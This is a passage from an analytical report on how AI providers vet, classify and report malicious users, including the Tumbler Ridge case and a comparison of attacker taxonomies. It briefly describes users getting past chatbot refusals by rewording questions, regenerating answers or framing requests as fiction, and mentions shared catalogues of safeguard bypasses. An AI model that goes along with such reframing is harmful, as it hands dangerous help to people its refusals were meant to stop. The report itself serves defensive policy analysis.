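These programmes use past activities mostly as evidence in an applicant's favour. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show that it has recently received public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent test report or client reference. This is good evidence that somebody does security work, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, also claimed to have earned bug bounties.

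Only the background checks on Anthropic's list are likely to reveal a conviction, and they apply to the two higher tiers. The organisation attests that it carries them out, and Anthropic's lists of documents don't include the results. Leaving the checks to the employer is reasonable, because it can interview its staff and check references, but Anthropic then relies on the employer's honesty. An individual applicant for Defense Access has no employer to do the checks.

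Vetting also makes an account more valuable to a thief. Red Team Access and Specialized Access therefore don't work with API keys, and Defense Access will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key, which criminals can't copy over the internet. Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI says a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts and ask their owners to reapply.

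Neither company presents vetting as proof of good conduct. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and it requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. Both companies judge what members do after approval.

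The rules also exclude people for reasons other than their own record. A small firm with two certified testers can apply for Red Team Access, but an independent tester with twenty years of honest work can't. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Judging applicants by their circumstances in this way may reduce the danger of capabilities passing to someone else.

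### The privacy objection

Identity checks worry many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic introduced one in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes. Botcrawl's *Claude Now Requires ID Verification Through Persona* says that many privacy-minded users are troubled by the identity record itself, whoever holds it. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness, a divorce or a corrupt employer may speak less freely if the account is linked to their legal name.

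Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum needed, doesn't train models on the data and doesn't share it for marketing. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The contract limits Persona to verification and fraud prevention.

These replies address the fear that the company will exploit the data for profit better than they address Botcrawl's point, because thieves could still break into Persona and courts can order disclosure. Anthropic has promised not to share the data except in response to valid legal demands. For a dissident in a country whose courts serve the government, that exception matters more than the promise about marketing.

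A better reply is to limit who has to take the check. Both companies let people use their ordinary models for everyday security work without joining a programme, so the strictest checks apply to people who want help that could easily harm someone else. Anthropic's separate integrity checks are harder to defend this way, because a user who wants nothing special may also have to take one and can't easily tell why.

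### What AI companies tell one another

If AI companies share information about misuse, a company could learn about the past activities of someone it has never dealt with. The main arrangement for sharing runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from the most advanced models.

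The agreement covers less than a provider might want. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: vulnerabilities, such as ways past a model's safeguards; threats; and dangerous capabilities. "Threats" means attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members may share information about the people behind them. This definition covers someone who uses stolen API keys or copies a rival's model, but it doesn't obviously cover a paying customer who defrauds pensioners or a user who describes plans to hurt a classmate. If one company bans either of these last two, the others may never learn of it through this agreement.

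Copying has received the most public attention. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The companies share a commercial interest in preventing copying, because each loses when a competitor trains on its outputs. They have less to gain from spending staff time on a warning about a small-time fraudster who has moved to another company's service.

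The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged, among other things, collections of methods for getting past safeguards. It gives no figures for people or accounts, so outsiders can't tell how often the arrangement has caught someone who moved from one company to another. The Forum also planned a trial with AI companies that aren't members. This would help because an actor can move after a ban to xAI, Mistral or any of the Chinese laboratories, which don't belong to the Forum.

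In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against confusing information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. The distinction affects what others learn about a person's history, because a warning to another company needs enough detail for that company to recognise the actor later, while a report to a regulator may only need to describe what happened.

Technical clues are safer to share than names. When Anthropic banned the French agency behind about 70 fake news sites, it published sample web addresses and an identifier that tied the sites to one account. A website listed by mistake may lose some traffic until somebody corrects the error, but every company that trusts the list may turn away a person named by mistake. Anthropic has overturned some bans on appeal, which shows that such mistakes happen, so a company that shares names would also have to share its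 reversals.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to a Canadian minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules then required for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account and reported it to the police.

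The Wall Street Journal analysed more than 28,000 exchanges from the two accounts, going back to August 2023, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026). The user had imagined mass shootings in at least 39 conversations. About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police, and some investigators wanted to call because they thought the user might be planning real violence. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they took the messages for fantasy and partly to protect the user's privacy.

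ChatGPT had tried to discourage the user in more than 2,000 messages and had often suggested contacting a doctor or the emergency services. The user still obtained some information about violence by rewording questions, asking for new answers or presenting the subject as fiction. Two days after the ban, the user returned on the other account and had similar conversations for months.

That second account already existed when OpenAI closed the first. According to O'Leary, the company's system for catching repeat offenders looks for banned users who then try to create a new account. A system that works this way could easily miss someone who already had a second account. OpenAI had records of both accounts, but nobody had linked them before the attack.

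People still disagree about what OpenAI should have concluded in June. The Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats", whereas OpenAI found no imminent plan. Hindsight makes it easy to read the conversations as a plan. Many people write violent stories or describe revenge they will never take, and reviewers who had seen hundreds of such accounts might reasonably have found this one hard to distinguish. But the disagreement among OpenAI's staff suggests that at least some trained investigators could see the warning signs at the time.

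A referral might not have prevented the attack, as the police may have lacked grounds to act. But it would have given the conversations to people who can look up earlier complaints, visits to the home and firearms licences, and who can visit the person themselves. An AI company can't do any of this. The company was judging whether the danger was credible from only part of the evidence, and the authorities who might have held the rest didn't know it was making that decision.

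### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now uses a looser test for when to tell the police about a user. The user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. OpenAI changed the test some months before the letter, but Global News could not get the company to say exactly when. The date matters because the looser test helps with old cases only if someone reviews the accounts that OpenAI closed under the stricter one.

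In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, and its regular reports on the subject start in early 2027. The number alone doesn't show whether the new test works. More useful figures would be how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many led them to someone harmless, such as a novelist, and how many later attackers OpenAI had reviewed but not referred.

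According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT to give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. This second measure uses past activity, but the consequences of a mistake are mild because a person the system misjudges gets a vaguer answer rather than a visit from the police.

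The courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. Families of the victims have sued, and British Columbia and the local school board filed their own case in California on 21 September. No court has ever applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Some of the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In October, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the company was also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

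In June, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The bill includes protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026) notes in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a separate one.

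A legal duty to warn would probably produce more referrals, many of them about harmless people, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a strong reason to report doubtful cases. Those people would then have something like a police record. Another provider that learned of it might count it as past activity, even if the person had only written something alarming.

### People with no record at all

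Even if companies, employers and the police shared all their information, they would learn nothing about a person who has never offended. Research on lone attackers suggests there are many such people. Gill, Horgan and Deckert's *Bombing Alone* (2014) studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. About 41% had a previous conviction, so a check of criminal records would have missed most of them.

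Newer work on American mass shooters gives a higher figure. The Violence Project, a research group, compiled a database of 172 people who carried out public mass shootings between 1966 and 2019, and about 65% of them had a criminal record. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the studies cover different crimes and a criminal record is a broader category than a conviction. In both studies, at least a third of the attackers would have passed a check of their criminal history.

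A record is even rarer among people who defraud their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members about cases they have investigated, regularly finds that nearly nine in ten offenders had never been charged with or convicted of fraud. This is partly because employers tend not to hire known fraudsters for jobs that involve money. Companies also prefer to dismiss thieves quietly, so some of these offenders may have stolen before without being charged.

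Suppose that 20% of comparable adults have a conviction (an invented figure) and that 41% of lone attackers do. If one customer in a million is planning an attack, the rate would be about two in a million among those with a conviction and 0.7 in a million among those without. Both risks are too low to justify treating a customer differently.

Models could make criminal records even less useful. The people in these studies committed crimes with the skills and tools available at the time, and models may let different people commit them. For example, 40 of the 100 people who commit some type of fraud each year might have a record. If a model lets another 100 people commit it, and only 10 of them have a record, the share with a record falls from 40% to 25%. A provider that had learned from past cases to look for known offenders would then miss three quarters of the fraudsters. Models could also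 have the opposite effect if experienced criminals adopt them faster. There is no good data yet on which effect is larger.

For a first offender, warning signs before the act matter more than any record. Gill and colleagues found that in about 64% of their cases, the person had told family or friends of their intention. Some people now also tell a chatbot, which gives the provider a chance to notice intentions that no police database contains. The provider has to judge those messages on their content and not treat the user's clean history as reassurance.

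A first offender who can't manage without a model is also easier to stop than an expert, because they have to keep asking for help and the provider can refuse at any step. An expert may ask one question and finish the job alone. The provider loses this advantage if the first offender can get the same help from an open-weight model.

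## Other ways to classify the same actors

OWASP's formula includes an actor's past activities, but a first offender has none to record. Most other schemes for classifying attackers either leave out past activities or record them separately from the description of the actor. The schemes also serve different purposes. Intel's library helps a company plan its defences, the STIX standard helps investigators share records, RAND's tiers help an AI company decide how much security it needs, and a taxonomy from 2026 helps developers design tests.

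### Intel's archetypes

Intel built its library because colleagues meant different things by words such as "spy" and "hacker". Intel describes each type of attacker by eight attributes:

- Intent: hostile or not.
- Access: inside the company or outside it.
- Outcome: what the attacker hopes to gain, such as stolen goods or a business advantage.
- Limits: how far the attacker will go in breaking the law.
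- Resources: from those of one individual to those of a government.
- Skill: from none to expert.
- Objective: whether the attacker means to copy, take, damage or destroy something.
- Visibility: whether the attacker hides the attack, hides only their identity, or hides neither.

Each archetype is a unique combination of these. Intel counts 22 archetypes, but its tables name only 21. People others would just call hackers fall into at least six archetypes, including the Cyber Vandal, who breaks in for thrills or prestige, and the Government Spy.

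Intel strongly recommends choosing the attributes of each type of actor before naming it, because people have preconceptions about what a name means. This advice also suits AI providers. Their investigators might overlook two undergraduates in Changsha if they were looking for a "government spy", but not if they were looking for skilled outsiders who secretly copy data.

Intel expects the attributes of each archetype in its library to stay much the same, so it rates recent activity separately, from low to high, and reviews that rating every six months. The rating describes a whole class of attackers rather than one person. Intel also warns that the library is not meant for identifying individuals or investigating actual incidents, but those tasks are most of what a provider does when it finds a suspicious account.

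Intel left motive out of the library in 2007 because it thought its defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money, according to Casey (2015) in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*. Its analysts changed their minds when they began using the library in risk assessments. A vandal seeking excitement, for example, may soon lose interest, while a spy who believes in a cause can work quietly for years.

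Casey lists ten motivations and distinguishes an organisation's motives from those of the people working for it. The workers who typed replies for the Chinese dating-app studio probably wanted wages, whatever its owners wanted. One of the ten motivations is coercion, which would describe any trafficking victims in the Cambodian scam network, whereas OWASP would count them as organised criminals. Casey suggests that earlier attempts to predict attacks from an organisation's motives may have failed because they confused those motives with the motives of its workers.

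Intel estimated that the library cut the time needed for one risk assessment by 30%, and Casey later gave a figure of 60% for risk management. Both figures measure how quickly colleagues could agree on definitions, so they aren't evidence that the library predicted attacks any better.

### STIX, a vocabulary for sharing records

STIX 2.1 (OASIS Open, 2025) is a standard format that companies and governments use to exchange information about attacks. It lists twelve types of actor plus "unknown". Some, such as "competitor" and "crime-syndicate", match OWASP's categories, while others, such as "activist" and "nation-state", are missing from OWASP's list. One actor can have several types at once.

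The "private-sector" type covers companies that develop and sell attack tools while their clients choose the targets. It fits a surveillance vendor such as S2T better than OWASP's category for corporations does. STIX also records an actor's role, such as sponsor, director or malware author, so it could be used to distinguish the toolmakers from the users in the network that Microsoft sued.

STIX grades sophistication on seven levels and rates resources separately, because a highly skilled attacker may have no money. The levels depend heavily on whether actors make their own tools. A "minimal" actor uses other people's scripts without fully understanding them, an "advanced" actor can write tools that exploit known flaws, and an "innovator" discovers new flaws.

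This scale doesn't account for how much of the work an AI model did. Someone who can't program can ask a model to write the tool, and an analyst who sees only the finished tool may grade that person as "advanced". The Changsha group would qualify as an innovator because of its suspected zero-days, although OASIS Open describes innovators as typically well-funded professionals working in teams.

STIX handles past activities better than the formula does. It stores them as links, for example from a campaign to the actor thought to be behind it, and from the actor to a real identity. lmodel's STIX reference pages also show a field for when the actor was last seen. A record can carry a confidence value from 0 to 100, so an analyst doesn't have to treat a doubtful link as certain. A provider that suspects, but isn't sure, that a new account belongs to a banned hacker could record this as a link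 with a confidence value, without merging the two histories.

### RAND's tiers and the cost of defence

In 2024 RAND published five tiers of attack for AI companies that want to protect their models' weights from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the tiers for the theft of research ideas:

| Tier | Effort comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
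|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
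| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The tiers classify operations rather than people, so a half-hearted attack by a capable gang belongs in tier 2. RAND puts insiders in tier 3 with crime syndicates, even though an insider may have no budget and little hacking skill, because the two take a similar investment to defend against. RAND also defines five levels of security by the tier that each can probably stop. For a company deciding how much to spend on security, these levels are more useful than knowing whether the thief would be a criminal or an employee.

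The tiers also work better than the STIX levels for AI-assisted operations, because they are based on how much effort professionals would need to do the same work. If the French-speaking hacktivist did what ten professionals would have needed months to do, the campaign counts as tier 3 even though one person ran it. Someone still has to estimate that effort, and a provider may see only part of the operation.

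Attackers don't always need to be in a high tier to carry out a serious attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which methods each tier could use, and the experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials and badly configured systems. The hacktivist's campaign depended on exposed credentials.

### The attackers in AI companies' safety policies

AI developers publish safety policies that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what precautions they will take. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve of these policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

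The descriptions differ greatly in detail. Magic, a company that builds coding models, imagines a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million worth of computing power to attack critical infrastructure. Microsoft refers to "low-skilled" and "low-to-medium skilled" cyberattackers without saying how to tell them apart. Zhang found no description of an attacker for either area in the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia.

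Anthropic's policies describe weapon-makers in some detail, including people with only an undergraduate science degree and teams with moderate resources and expert help. But Zhang found no description of a cyberattacker in the policies, even though Anthropic has published detailed accounts of real ones.

The wording may have changed since April. Anthropic and Meta had both revised their policies in the three weeks before the survey, though Magic's was nearly two years old.

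Zhang also points out that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions of this kind. They have the most reason to think about attackers in advance, because they can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's own scheme divides each of six attributes into tiers, identified by a letter and a number:

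| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Types prompts into existing products | Does things with AI that experts thought impossible | STIX levels, adapted to AI |
| Domain knowledge (P1–P5) | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Theories of how people acquire skill |
| Organisation (C1–C5) | One to four people who do everything | 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge | A model of terrorist groups, applied to 254 cases |
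| Infrastructure (I1–I4) | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Differences in access, control and scale |
| Money (F1–F5) | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | What past attacks cost |
| Time (T1–T5) | Under a day | Over six months | How long terrorists planned and intruders stayed hidden |

Zhang bases the money tiers mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For the higher tiers, Zhang uses the costs of the 11 September 2001 attacks, about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million.

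The time tiers have a weaker basis. Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases Zhang drew on had usable dates. For hacking, Zhang uses the time intruders spent in a network before they were detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that this measure leaves out preparation time. A short stay may also reflect quick defenders rather than a hurried attacker.

The tiers may not fit offenders other than terrorists well, because so much of the evidence comes from terrorism. Zhang limits the scheme to weapons and cyberattacks, so it was not meant to cover romance scams or stalking.

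Two companies using the same defined tiers could easily disagree about where a real person belongs, since even an invented one can be hard to place. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with "minimal experience with AI systems beyond the basic consumer interfaces". Zhang places this person in S2, which is for people who run models on equipment they control, but S1 seems to fit better.

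### Why intent and history are missing

Zhang's scheme includes only capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. It leaves out past behaviour because a developer uses the scheme before releasing a model, when outsiders have not yet had a chance to misuse it. Catalogues of attackers' techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, can describe only what people have already done.

Zhang doesn't argue separately for leaving out intent, but the choice makes sense for a test, because a tester can assume that the imagined person means harm and find out how far that person would get. Zhang's two worked examples have motives, ideology in one and money in the other, but the tiers don't record them.

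After release, a developer can read a customer's requests, which may reveal a purpose, but it usually can't see the customer's bank balance, colleagues or laboratory. It would have to guess most of the six attributes for a real account.

### The case against starting from the attacker

Shostack warns that projects to model attackers often fail. In his example, a team starts with a simple label such as "terrorist" and is soon arguing about whether the terrorist has a state sponsor and access to government laboratories. The alternative is to build detailed characters from research, including interviews with real attackers if they agree, but few companies are likely to do this.

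Shostack reprints a set of eight characters that Microsoft staff based on FBI records of cyberattacks, sorting the attackers by motive and skill. One is a computer technician whose chief motive is fame, but who also repeatedly attacks the local library's website over a 25-cent late fee, which sounds more like a grudge. The detail makes the character believable, but it also shows that even an invented person can fit a category only loosely.

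Defenders can avoid these arguments by listing what the system can do, working out which of those capabilities could cause serious harm, and restricting them for all users. The proposals to judge an AI model's answers by how dangerous they are, instead of guessing at the user's purpose, follow this approach.

Defenders can also classify events. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains, such as misuse, biased results and theft of intellectual property. All 133 incidents from 2025 that Huwyler reviewed fitted one of the nine, and 81 (61%) were misuse. Classifying them didn't require knowing who was responsible. But it is easy to fit every incident into categories this broad. Huwyler's "misuse" includes deepfakes, disinformation and staff who use AI tools without approval, so the label alone wouldn't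 help a provider choose a response.

A general-purpose model is also an awkward system to start from. Shostack remarks that attackers seldom use a product's features as the designers intended. But fraudsters can use a chatbot's ordinary letter-writing as intended. A provider can't remove that feature, so at some point it has to consider who is asking and why.

### The case for naming the actor

Zhang argues that a test of a model's dangerous abilities means little unless the testers say what kind of attacker it represents. Every such test makes assumptions about the attacker, because the testers have to decide how many attempts to allow, how much to spend and what the attacker already knows.

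The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is about 10% for an impatient amateur who makes five attempts and about 87% for someone with the time and money to make a hundred. A developer that reports either figure without saying which kind of attacker it assumes could mislead readers.

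Spending has a similar effect. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when testers let them do more computing. Tests on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a wealthy attacker could achieve.

The choice of attacker also affects whom a developer should recruit for a test and what the test should measure. Calling two of Zhang's example attackers "moderately capable" would hide these differences. The graduate researcher already knows microbiology, so a test should involve people with similar training and measure whether the model helps them plan. The criminal group of five has money and technical skill but knows little about its targets, so a test should measure how much the model speeds up research on a target.

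Under Zhang's proposal, outside auditors would check whether each test matched the attacker the developer had described beforehand. Nobody has yet shown that this would make the results more accurate, and a developer could still choose a conveniently weak attacker. But readers could at least see that choice and object to it.

Shostack's warning applies less to testing than to other uses of attacker models. A tester needs a clear assumption about the attacker, which can be useful even if no real attacker matches it. Predicting who will attack, and how, is much harder. A provider investigating a live account instead has to find out what it can about an actor who already exists.

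### Four actors under three schemes

The table below classifies four actors using OWASP's formula, Zhang's attributes and ARiES, which is Anthropic's score for malicious accounts. The state-sponsored group GTG-1002 and the hacktivist using stolen keys are real. The biologist is a composite of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases. The fourth actor, who uses an ordinary chatbot to make sexual images of an acquaintance, is invented. The ratings are the author's judgement, except for GTG-1002's ARiES score, which Anthropic published. Ranges show uncertainty.

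| Actor | OWASP's formula | Zhang's attributes | ARiES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Capabilities high; intentions hostile; past activities largely unknown | S3, P4, C4–C5, I3–I4, F3–F5, T3–T5 | 100 |
| Hacktivist on stolen keys | Capabilities high; intentions hostile; past activities hidden behind other customers' records | S3, P3–P4, C1, I2, F1–F2, T3–T4 | High on threat, vulnerability and impact |
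| Biologist of unknown purpose | Capabilities high; intentions unknown; past activities perhaps a list of publications | S1, P4–P5, C1–C5, I2–I4, F1–F5, T4–T5 | Low on threat, medium on vulnerability, high on potential impact |
| Person making sexual images of an acquaintance | Capabilities low; intended act clear; past activities usually blank | S1, P1, C1, I1, F1, T1 | Low on threat, medium on vulnerability and impact |

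The published ARiES study covers only accounts involved in cyberattacks, so applying it to the last two actors extends it beyond that scope. The next table shows the response that each classification would support, again in the author's judgement.

| Actor | OWASP's formula | Zhang's attributes | ARiES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Ban and refer to the authorities | Verify anyone who wants help with advanced attacks | Ban |
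| Hacktivist on stolen keys | Refer to police | Verify, as for GTG-1002 | Ban, which here means cancelling the keys |
| Biologist of unknown purpose | Verify | Refuse the most dangerous work, or verify | Verify after a human review |
| Person making sexual images of an acquaintance | Refuse and ban; refer to police if the act may be a crime | None | Refuse, with low priority for a ban |

Zhang's attributes describe types of people rather than individual customers, so they never support a ban or a referral. They can help a developer decide before release which model abilities to withhold from everyone and which to reserve for people it has vetted.

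GTG-1002 is the easiest of the four to classify. It was skilled, organised and hostile, and it attacked important targets, so almost any scheme would rank it near the top. Agreement between schemes about such a group is therefore weak evidence that they work.

ARiES scores accounts, so in the hacktivist's case it would point to the owners of the stolen keys. The evidence about the hacker, including the list of victims, would be more useful to the police than to the provider, because the hacker had no account of their own for the provider to close.

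The formula's result for the biologist depends on how an analyst scores unknown intentions. Scoring them as zero could miss someone who is making a weapon, but scoring them high would make most working virologists look dangerous. Verification is a reasonable compromise, though confirming the biologist's employer and laboratory wouldn't reveal the purpose of the research. A provider might therefore refuse to help with the most dangerous work even when the user passes verification.

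The person making sexual images gets the lowest tier on all six of Zhang's attributes. This is accurate, because the act needs no expertise, money or accomplices and may take less than a minute. Under a scheme based on capacity, a provider therefore has no reason to act, however badly the images hurt the victim. But the provider can justify a refusal without classifying the user, because a photograph of a real person and an instruction to undress them are enough. Whether to call the police depends on local law and on other evidence, such as a threat to publish the images or signs that the victim is a child.

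None of the three schemes covers access to the victim, which makes an acquaintance especially dangerous. An acquaintance may have private photographs and know where the victim works, and can send the images to the victim's family. Intel's library comes closest with its attribute for access, but Intel meant access to a company's property, so a provider would have to ask about access to the victim instead.
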